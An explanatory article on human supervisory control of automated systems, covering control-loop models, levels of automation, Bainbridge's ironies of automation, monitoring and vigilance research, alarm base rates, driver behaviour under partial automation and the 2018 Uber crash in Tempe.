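# Human supervisory control of automated systems: monitoring, trust, takeover and override

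## How supervising an automated system differs from operating it by hand

Human supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automatic controller, watches it work and acts on the process only from time to time. Airline crews work this way when the autopilot flies, as do the staff of a power-station control room, the driver of a car that steers itself and, lately, people who hand office work to AI agents. Under manual control, a person continuously compares the actual state of a process with the desired state and corrects the difference. In both cases, the person responsible for the process is the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984) that the name comes from an analogy with the workplace, where a supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back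 in summary. In supervisory control, a computer does the subordinates' job.

### One task, two loops

In a factory, for example, machines may draw water from a tank at a rate that keeps changing, while the level should stay at two metres. Under manual control, an operator stands at the inlet valve, reads the level on a gauge, compares it with the two-metre mark and turns the valve. The gauge shows how the level responds, and the operator repeats the cycle. One person does the sensing, comparing and acting, and cannot leave the valve for long.

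The valve can be automated with a level sensor, a motor and a small computer. The sensor reads the level, the computer subtracts it from the target (the set point), and the motor moves the valve, perhaps ten times a second. The operator is no longer part of this fast loop, but sits in a control room and runs a slower, outer one. This involves glancing at the screen every few minutes, comparing what it shows with what the factory needs, changing the set point if the two differ, and on rare occasions taking over the valve.

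A driver can keep a car in its lane by hand or supervise a system that does it. Driving by hand, the driver compares the car's position with the lane and turns the wheel when the car drifts. With a lane-centring system on, a camera finds the lane markings, a computer works out how far off-centre the car is, and a motor turns the steering. The driver still looks at the road, but now has to compare the system's steering with what a competent driver would do, and act only when the two differ.

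### Manual control as continuous correction

Engineers can describe the hand-operated control loop with some precision. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) draws on recordings of a professional instructor pilot who watched an error signal on a cathode-ray screen. The pilot pressed a stiff stick, held between thumb and forefinger, to keep the error at zero while a random-looking signal disturbed it. The experimenters changed the simulated machinery between stick and screen from run to run.

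When the stick set the speed at which the output moved, the pilot's hand produced a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set the output's acceleration, which is harder to manage, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. A mildly unstable machine, which needed constant attention, brought the delay down to 0.07 seconds. So the pilot behaved differently with each machine. The pilot and the machine taken together, however, behaved in much the same way every time, and that regularity is McRuer's crossover model:

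$$Y_p(j\omega)\,Y_c(j\omega) \approx \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-j\omega\tau_e}}{j\omega}$$

- $Y_p$ describes the person: how an error on the display becomes a movement of the hand.
- $Y_c$ describes the process: how a movement of the hand becomes a change in the level, the heading or whatever else the person controls.
- $\omega$ is how fast the error swings back and forth, in radians per second. One full swing per second is about 6.3.
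- $j$ is the square root of minus one, which lets a single expression keep track of both the size and the timing of a swing.
- $\omega_c$ is the crossover frequency. The loop corrects errors that swing more slowly than this and does little about faster ones.
- $\tau_e$ is the effective delay in seconds, and $e$, the base of natural logarithms, carries it into the formula. The delay lumps together transport delays and the lags of nerve and muscle, according to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020).

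The process moves back towards its target at a speed proportional to the error $\tau_e$ seconds earlier. With a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second, a car ten centimetres off its line starts moving back at twenty centimetres per second after a delay of $\tau_e$ seconds.

The delay limits how strongly a person can correct errors. If the product of $\omega_c$ and $\tau_e$ reaches about 1.57 (half of pi), each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing, and the loop keeps oscillating. A delay of 0.14 seconds therefore limits the crossover frequency to about 11 radians per second, and a delay of 0.43 seconds limits it to about 3.7. McRuer and Krendel count holding a car's heading at low or moderate speed among the tasks where the control sets a speed. Keeping a lane position from nearby markings alone, with little view of the road ahead, is one of the harder tasks, where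 the control sets an acceleration. They also derive a rule of thumb that the mean squared error is about a twelfth of the mean squared signal if the target signal contains nothing faster than half the crossover frequency.

The model holds only for frequencies around the crossover, as *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) points out, and it describes a practised person giving full attention to one loop. The delays above come from one pilot, and McRuer and Krendel found them by sliding one trace over another until the two matched by eye. The formula does not account for a random component, which they call the remnant. They also emphasise that adapting to a difficult machine increases the pilot's stress, requires more concentration and leaves less reserve for coping with the unexpected. These effects are one good reason to give the loop to a computer.

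### What a supervisor does

Nobody has a comparable formula for the operator in the outer loop. In their report on a 1983 workshop of nine specialists, Sheridan and Hennessy conceded that engineers skilled at designing hand-operated systems were "neophytes" at designing supervised ones, and that no single model of the supervisor would be enough. Their report lists five functions that the supervisor performs in a cycle.

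Planning is deciding what the controller should do and when it should start and stop, such as holding the tank at two metres during production and emptying it on Sunday for cleaning. Instructing is entering that plan into the computer. Monitoring is watching normal automatic operation and adjusting set points as it runs. Intervening is interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, handle an emergency by hand or let maintenance staff in. Learning is taking from all this whatever will improve the next plan, such as the fact that demand jumps at six each morning. Sheridan's short undated essay *Automation* adds a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. The addition makes sense for the tank. An operator who sees the level fall has to know whether the sensor, the valve or a pipe has failed, because each failure requires a different action.

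The supervisor alternates between monitoring and small adjustments at short intervals, intervenes and then gives new instructions at longer ones, and changes the planning based on what they learn only over long periods. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's overall behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". One supervisor can also look after many low-level controllers at once, which is much of the economic appeal of supervisory control, but no supervisor can then be aware of everything in the system.

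Sheridan and Hennessy use "supervisory control" in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes a loop of its own through sensors and actuators, as the tank controller does. In the broad sense, the computer only has to stand between the person and the process, for instance by turning one command into a long sequence of valve movements without checking the result. The two can look alike from the control room because the operator sees and acts through the computer in both cases. The operator may therefore not know whether anything is checking the result.

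The simplest case in their report is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. At the other extreme is a nuclear power plant, where electronics trigger the emergency systems when conditions become extremely abnormal, for example by inserting the boron rods that stop the reaction. The operators do the follow-up and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. In 1984 the specialists still believed people were far better than any computer at finding the best course in non-routine circumstances, partly because no one could write down the equations and criteria for them.

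### Scales for how much the machine does

Sheridan has remarked that people outside the field tend to see a system as either manual or automatic, although pure cases are rare. The best-known attempt to describe the intermediate cases is in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles that sets out ten levels of automation. The version below follows the later wording in Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a US Army study of air defence that took the wording from Sheridan. The example is a navigation device choosing a route.

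| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The driver reads a paper map |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The device lists every route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows three routes |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the motorway |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It changes route when the driver taps "accept" |
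| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It changes route in ten seconds unless the driver taps "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It changes route and announces the change |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The change appears only if the driver opens a menu |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | It announces only delays above a threshold in its software |
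| 10 | Acts on its own and ignores the person | A driverless taxi picks the route and accepts no objection |

Most of these steps concern who proposes, approves or hears about a decision, and they hardly cover gathering the information it rests on. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. For the tank, a sensor that sends the level to the control room automates information acquisition. Software that predicts when the tank will run dry automates information analysis. A message recommending the standby valve automates the choice of action, and a motor that opens the valve automates its execution. A factory could fully automate the sensing and prediction and still leave a person to choose the action and open the valve. Researchers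 combine the stages with the levels to rank systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the whole task the machine does and how independently it does it.

Road vehicles have their own scale, set out in SAE International's engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It divides up the driving task, and its numbers do not correspond to Sheridan and Verplank's.

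| SAE level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The driver steers and controls speed | An ordinary car, even one with emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed, but not both | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial automation | The system does both, and the driver must watch the road throughout | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
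| 3, conditional automation | The system drives under set conditions; the driver may look away but must take over on request | A system for motorway traffic jams |
| 4, high automation | The system drives under set conditions and needs no one to take over | A driverless taxi confined to part of a city |
| 5, full automation | The system drives wherever a human driver could | A car with no restriction on roads or weather |

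For an operator, the most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is on. At Level 2 it steers and controls speed, which is nearly all of the driving that passengers can see, but the driver must still watch for what the system misses. The line between Levels 3 and 4 has also caused trouble. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer statement of it as the main revision that year, alongside new terms for people who support vehicles remotely. A car with no driver may therefore still have a remote supervisor.

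All three schemes describe the division of labour the designer intended. They omit much of what determines whether a person can do the remaining part, including how often the automation fails, how many seconds the operator has when it does, and how well the operator understands it. Suppose that one Level 2 car makes a dangerous steering error every ten kilometres and another, rated at the same level, makes one every hundred thousand. The driver of the worse car gets constant practice at catching errors, while the driver of the better one may never have seen any. A higher level is not automatically safer, either. SAE also excludes systems that only warn the driver from its scale, on the ground that they neither drive nor change the driver's role, but a driver who relies on a blind-spot light may well look over the shoulder less often.

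The SAE scale has drawn enough criticism that *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of that criticism alongside that of the standard. In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that the more general models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real settings. The levels are still useful for describing what a system does, but they are a much less reliable guide to how its operator will perform.

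### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about human oversight often use a coarser vocabulary. An operator is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until the operator does something, such as approving a proposal. An operator is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. An operator is *out of the loop* if the system acts without approval and the operator has no realistic chance to intervene. On the ten-level scale, Levels 1 to 5 put the operator in the loop, and Level 6 puts the operator on the loop. Level 7 is a borderline case because the system reports to the operator only after acting, which helps only if the action is reversible. Levels 8 to 10 leave the operator out of the loop, or nearly so.

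The Patriot air-defence missile system shows how one crew can move between these positions. Earlier gun crews had aimed and fired by hand. Patriot moved much of the decision-making to a computer, and Hawley and colleagues describe its operators as having gone from moment-to-moment control to managing a pool of resources. In both Gulf wars the system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it, which put them on the loop. But Patriot units also fired on their own side an unacceptable number of times, especially in the second war, which Hawley and colleagues attribute to the system's misclassification of radar tracks. The operators had the authority to stop a launch, but they could use it to prevent such an error only if they recognised the wrong classification before the missile left.

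Hawley and colleagues adopt Sheridan's distinction between *traded* and *shared* control. Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic trades control, because the computer takes the task over from the person. Under shared control, the person and the computer handle different parts of the task at the same time, as when a driver steers while cruise control holds the speed. Sharing control requires deciding who should do which part, while trading it requires deciding when to hand control over and when to take it back, which a fixed level of automation does not specify.

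Psychologists use "out of the loop" in a different sense from the one above, to describe a person who has lost track of a process because a machine has been doing their task. A Level 2 driver whose mind has wandered for a minute is out of the loop in this sense, although by design they are still on the loop, with working pedals and full legal responsibility. Rules and system descriptions usually define a person's formal position, but the person's ability to use it depends on attention and skill.

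### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of why that gap opens. It argues mainly from process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and concludes that automating a process paradoxically leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. Some steps in the argument are matters of logic, and experiments could overturn others.

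Bainbridge writes that designers who see people as unreliable and inefficient try to eliminate them from the system. They automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. These consist of monitoring the automatic system and, if it fails, either taking over or calling someone more experienced. The operator gets the leftover tasks almost by definition. Bainbridge adds that these tasks may form an arbitrary collection and that designers may have given little thought to supporting them. This is an empirical claim about design practice, and she offers no survey to support it. She also remarks that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble, but that people who collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them.

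An operator who only supervises also loses practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with the fewest possible actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. She argues that physical skills fade without use, and that "gain and timing" fade first. In the crossover model, gain is how strongly a person reacts to an error and timing is how late they react, and the product of the two determines whether the loop settles or oscillates. An operator who has spent years watching may therefore make the process oscillate after taking over, and may be unable to tell whether the gauge shows a fault in the plant or the effect of a clumsy correction. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

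According to Bainbridge, knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. An operator also needs time to build a picture of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator called by an alarm to a sudden failure does not have that time.

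These claims about skill and knowledge can be tested, but her evidence for them is indirect. Comparing novices with experts shows what people gain from practice, but not how much of it an expert loses after five years of monitoring, or whether manual skill fades sooner than knowledge. Answering those questions requires measuring the same operators over time, or comparing operators with different amounts of recent manual work.

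Bainbridge argues that monitoring is difficult, citing laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Whether this finding applies to control rooms is an empirical question. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, because feedback compensates for the fault's effects. If a tank held at a level of two metres springs a leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays at two metres. The operator sees no change in the level until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

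The plant owner installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge reasons that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. No one can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owner chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, there is no clear basis for the operator's judgement to prevail, and she concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

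This step is more an argument from premises than a finding, and it is stronger in some cases than in others. Checking a result can be far easier than producing it. An operator with an independent gauge can see that a tank is overflowing without retracing the controller's calculations. The difficulty is real when the result appears too late to correct, or when all the operator's information comes through the same computer. How often supervisors are in that position is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a water tank, a missile battery and an automated medical diagnosis.

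Some of the experiments Bainbridge reports found advantages to automation, and she did not conclude that people should go back to manual control. In work by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator with many demands, overall control was better with an autopilot. Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse found that pilots under autopilot reported less depth of planning when the environment was abnormal but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Whether automation weakens or helps operators therefore seems to depend on how busy they would otherwise be and how they use the freed attention. Bainbridge inferred that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need anyone to intervene. Where alarms are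 frequent, operators get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it as part of normal work.

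## Watching for rare failures

A supervisor spends most of a shift watching for faults that rarely happen, and Bainbridge doubted that anyone could keep this up for long. To catch a fault, the supervisor has to look at the right display at the right time and then recognise what is on it, and can fail at either step. Engineers studied the timing first because they could calculate it.

### How often to look

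In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders treated a person watching instruments as a device that samples a signal. Under a theorem he borrowed from communications engineering, separate readings can reconstruct a continuous signal only if at least two of them fall in each cycle of its fastest component. The frequency of that component, in cycles per second or hertz (Hz), is the signal's bandwidth, $W$, so an operator needs to look $2W$ times per second to keep track of the signal. If the fastest swings in a tank's level take 20 seconds, the bandwidth is 0.05 Hz and the operator should look every 10 seconds.

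Senders tested the rule on five undergraduates, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, report that each extra hertz of bandwidth brought 2.44 more looks per second, not far from the 2 that the rule predicted. In later experiments Senders used six dials, two of them very slow, and the increase per hertz dropped to 0.61. On the line Senders fitted to those data, people looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the rule required, and at the fastest about half as often. Senders suspected that people kept forgetting where the slow pointers stood.

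Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and found almost the same line relating looks to bandwidth. They also recorded pointer and eye movements together, which 1960s equipment could not do. The students checked the dials at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was close to the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked more at fast-moving pointers. Looks followed bandwidth more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel than when they were in the corners, where each look took a longer eye movement. The students responded within half a second to only about half of the threshold crossings. The rate was 31% on the slowest dial and at least 47% on every other dial.

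The psychologist Christopher Wickens has a model that combines these influences. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) lists four: people look more at places that stand out, where they expect something to happen, or where an event would matter, and less at places that take effort to reach. So they rarely look at a display that changes slowly and sits at the edge of the workspace, even if it is valuable. Automation that works well tends to produce such displays. When the level stays at two metres or the car stays in its lane, the operator has almost no reason to look at the screen again.

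### Why a rational supervisor looks less

Senders' rule includes no penalty for looking. Sheridan added one in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), which sets out a procedure for choosing the interval between looks that gives the highest overall payoff. Before each look, the supervisor estimates the value of the new information, given that they will use it to reset the controls, and weighs that against the penalty for looking.

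A stripped-down calculation for the tank shows how the failure rate enters. Suppose that faults occur at random at an average rate $\lambda$, that each does damage at a steady rate $h$ until the operator sees it, and that each look costs $c$ in attention taken from other work. If the operator looks at intervals of $T$, a fault goes unseen for $T/2$ on average. The cost per minute, $C$, and the interval $T^{*}$ that makes it smallest are

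$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

Suppose each check costs ten cents and an undetected fault wastes $20 a minute. If a fault occurs every 100 minutes, the operator should check once a minute. If a fault occurs every 10,000 minutes, or about once a week, the best interval is ten minutes. The more reliable equipment reduces the total cost of checks and faults from 20 cents a minute to 2 cents. But the average fault now goes unnoticed for five minutes instead of half a minute, and does $100 of damage instead of $10. An operator who checks at the best interval will still look inattentive to someone investigating that one fault.

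People in laboratories do not follow the arithmetic perfectly, and they sometimes look too often. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which participants had to predict a randomly varying signal and paid for each look at it. They tended to avoid long gaps between looks even when long gaps were the best strategy. The students who kept returning to the slow dials also looked too often. In both experiments, however, there was always some movement to see, whereas a supervisor of reliable automation may look a thousand times and find nothing.

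### The vigilance decrement

Even an operator who looks at the display often enough may miss a fault. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators could keep an effective watch for the Royal Air Force. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he describes a pointer that stepped round a blank clock face once a second and, at rare and irregular moments, jumped two steps. Participants watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in cyber-intrusion monitoring, semi-automated train driving and industrial process control.

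Researchers still disagree about why detection rates fall during a watch. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such tasks, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from an ordinary event, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. A simple count of misses does not separate the two. Raja Parasuraman reported in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979) that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to hold a comparison in memory. In less demanding tasks, a falling detection rate can come from a stricter criterion instead. This may be reasonable, because someone who has learned that signals are rare should want stronger evidence before reporting one.

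Researchers also disagree about what happens to the watcher's attention. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), argue that a dull watch is demanding and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Thomson, Besner and Smilek, in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), think the supply stays the same but the person's control over it weakens, so more of it goes to mind-wandering. The difference matters in practice because a tired watcher needs rest, while a bored one might do better with more to do. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) suggests that there may be more than one cause, since the data pointed to a shift in criterion, a loss of sensitivity and lapses of attention.

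Mackworth's participants had nothing to do except watch, and most supervisors have other work. That difference turns out to matter a good deal.

### The complacency experiment

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people without pilot training do several tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in a set of tanks, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the automation failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to notice it and correct it by hand.

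For some participants, the automation handled a constant share of the engine faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation varied caught about 82% of its failures, compared with about 33% for those whose automation was constant. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability changed.

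That last result is hard to explain by fatigue or a hard-to-read display, because participants easily caught the same kind of fault on the same gauges once the joystick and fuel-tank tasks were removed. When they had several tasks to monitor, participants seem to have learned what to expect of the automation and shifted their attention to work that visibly needed it. Changes in the automation's reliability kept them from forming a stable expectation. Automation that misses one fault in eight is very unreliable by airliner standards, so the experiment can show how people divide their attention when failures come every few minutes, but not when they come every few years.

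### When reduced checking is an error

Some researchers object to the word "complacency", which appears in the experiment's title. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who wrote in 2000, "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". The objection has merit, because a missed failure does not prove that the operator checked too little. In the tank example, even the best schedule leaves a weekly fault unseen for five minutes on average. Before calling an operator complacent, an investigator needs a standard for how often to check and a record of how often the operator did.

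*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In that simulation, the same way had the lowest penalty however reliable the automation was, whereas in the tank example the best choice depends directly on the fault rate. By this measure, people in earlier experiments whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than necessary. So at least some of the behaviour that researchers call complacency does depart from the best strategy.

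Reduced checking makes sense when damage builds up slowly and the operator has better uses for the time. In a car, the damage comes all at once. Suppose a steering error leads to a crash unless the driver sees it within two seconds. A driver who looks every 20 seconds catches one such error in ten, and one who looks every two seconds catches them all. Each look adds the same small amount of protection, so if one look is worthwhile, all of them are. If continuous watching costs $18 an hour and a crash costs $1 million, watching is worthwhile unless dangerous errors are rarer than about one in 55,000 hours of driving, which is more than most people drive in a lifetime. Other figures would move the threshold, and the driver may well leave out the part of the loss that falls on pedestrians. But whatever the figures, it makes no sense to look up only from time to time, as people tend to do.

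The operator also has to know the failure rate, and personal experience is a poor guide to it. Suppose a lane-centring system makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 trips. After 300 trips, about three-quarters of its users will have seen no error. But 300 trips without an error are only enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, error rates above roughly one in 100. Most drivers would find such a run far more reassuring than that evidence warrants, and the resulting trust is one reason people check less. The average error rate can also mislead. If most errors happen at roadworks, a driver who has never used the system there has learned almost nothing about those errors.

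### Why alarms do not remove the problem

Engineers usually have a machine watch for failures and alert the operator, but when failures are rare, most alerts can be false even if the alarm is accurate. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of failures and goes off falsely in 1% of normal checks, and one check in 1,000 involves a failure. In 100,000 checks, the alarm would detect 99 of the 100 failures and go off falsely 999 times, so only about 9% of alerts would be real.

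| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No failure | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is 9%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

The detector's false alarms outnumber its real ones because normal checks outnumber failures by 999 to one, not because the detector is bad. If the engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, half the alarms would be real, but with most sensors they could do that only by missing more failures. If the equipment improves and only one check in 10,000 involves a failure, the share of real alarms falls to about 1% at the original false-alarm rate. *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, a 1998 conference collection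 edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, includes a chapter by Parasuraman and Peter Hancock on using this kind of calculation to set warning systems. In practice, designers often choose the threshold without considering how rare the failure is, and operators who have answered ten false alarms start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

An alarm that is wrong 91% of the time is still worth checking. When it sounds, the probability that there is a failure rises from 0.1% to 9%, which easily justifies a glance at an independent gauge but not shutting down the plant.

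An alarm also affects how often the operator should look while it is quiet. The chance of a failure is then about one in 99,000, roughly a hundred times lower than without an alarm. By the square-root formula for the tank, a rational operator would look about a tenth as often. The failures that remain are the ones the alarm cannot detect, so the operator has the least reason to look when the alarm would miss a failure.

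### What drivers do with partial automation

Millions of ordinary people now have to watch for rare failures in partially automated cars, and their eyes are easy to film. Their monitoring is likely to suffer when the car steers, because steering by hand forces a driver to look. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) cites work from the 1980s which found that a driver who steers manually has to look at the road and correct the wheel at least every three seconds. Drivers using cruise control still have to do this, but a system that also steers lets them choose whether to look.

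In the studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed, drivers completed 12% more of a task on an in-car screen with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161% more when automation handled both speed and steering. They rated their workload at 43.5 on a 100-point scale when driving manually and 22.7 when both were automated. However, much of this evidence came from simulators, and some of the systems allowed the driver to look away.

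*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis that covers only partial automation, in which the driver must keep watching. It combines 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. The effects below are standardised differences between manual and partially automated driving; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

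| What the researchers measured | Difference with partial automation | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | None (0.04) | Signs of publication bias |
| Looking away from the road | More (0.51) | No sign of publication bias; similar on roads and in simulators |
| Side tasks, all studies | Slightly more (0.28) | Signs of publication bias |
| Side tasks, simulators only | Much more (0.76) | Three samples |
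| Side tasks, real roads only | No clear difference (0.11) | Seven samples |

The workload result varied somewhat by method. Physiological measures such as heart rate showed no difference between manual and automated driving. Drivers tended to rate manual driving as harder, but the difference was clear only in studies that gave them a side task in both conditions. In reaction-time tests, drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, and slower responses usually mean that driving is taking up more of their capacity. Responses were a little slower with the automation on, which would suggest that supervising is slightly harder. But Vasta and Biondi warn that drivers can also respond slowly because they have too little to do and their attention has drifted, so the test cannot settle whether supervising is harder or duller than driving manually.

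They suspect that drivers look away because supervising bores them. This could be true even though they found no change in workload, if drivers make up for the dull task by glancing at the scenery until they are as busy as before. Ordinary sampling explains the glances at least as well, since the car no longer needs a correction every three seconds and the driver can look elsewhere. The data do not separate the two explanations.

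Most of these studies covered a single drive lasting five minutes to three hours. On real roads, a researcher usually monitored the driver, and few people read their messages in front of an experimenter. The few studies that followed drivers for longer are more informative, but their results are mixed. All of the following come from Vasta and Biondi's review.

Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation active, the drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer in total, and their longest glances away were longer. They were no more likely to do side tasks overall, but they browsed on their phones more. Dunn and colleagues (2021) studied two groups using at least a year of data. The 30 drivers in one group looked away more and did more visual and manual side tasks with partial automation, while the 120 in the other showed no such difference.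 Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed ten drivers for four weeks and found more phone handling with the automation on in the second part of the driving, but not in the first. Cooper and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive for at least 40 minutes a day over six to eight weeks. They did no more side tasks with automation than without it. They did the fewest when they could choose whether to switch it on, which suggests that telling people to use a system, as most experiments do, may change how they behave.

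In two further studies that compared drivers with and without experience of partial automation, only the experienced drivers did more side tasks when it was on. This may be because people check often at first and then less as trouble-free hours accumulate. But people who like doing other things at the wheel may also be the first to buy such cars, and two studies are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

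This evidence does not measure how often drivers miss a failure, which matters most. A glance away is a risk only if something happens during it. Guidelines from the US road-safety regulator treat single glances of more than two seconds as a danger sign, but the regulator wrote them for people who were steering. On the present evidence, partial automation makes drivers look away more, including on real roads. The evidence that it makes them take up other activities is weaker, at least in the first weeks of use.

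### The Tempe crash

Private drivers receive little training and no pay for watching. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person behind the wheel was a paid employee whose job was to watch the road and the system and to intervene if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

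The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path with each switch. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, because the system produced false alarms and braking hard for something that isn't there is also dangerous. The warning to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

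The operator had been looking down for most of those 5.6 seconds, and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg. A phone in the car was streaming a television programme. The Tempe police estimated that the operator had spent about a third of the whole drive looking down. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and they named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

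The board also listed Uber's own decisions as contributing factors. The company had at first put two people in each test car, but it cut this to one a few months before the crash. It switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. The board found that Uber had no adequate means of dealing with complacency in its operators, although complacency was predictable when one person sat alone in a car that nearly always drove itself correctly.

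The criminal case dealt only with the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Watching a television programme at the wheel is an error by any of the standards above, since a crash takes seconds and test software fails far more often than once in 55,000 hours. But Uber relied on one person's continuous attention to keep its tests safe, although the task offered almost nothing to hold that attention and the warning came too late to make up for a lapse.

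## What operators lose when automation does the work

The operator in Tempe was looking away from the road, but even an operator who is watching closely may respond more slowly and clumsily than someone who has been doing the task by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. After a machine has been doing a task for them, people become worse at detecting faults, understanding them and performing the task themselves.

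When automation does the work, operators can lose both situation awareness and skill. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and an operator can lose it within minutes. Skill fades over months or years. A driver who has lost track of the traffic needs time to look around, but a driver who has not steered on ice for five winters needs practice.

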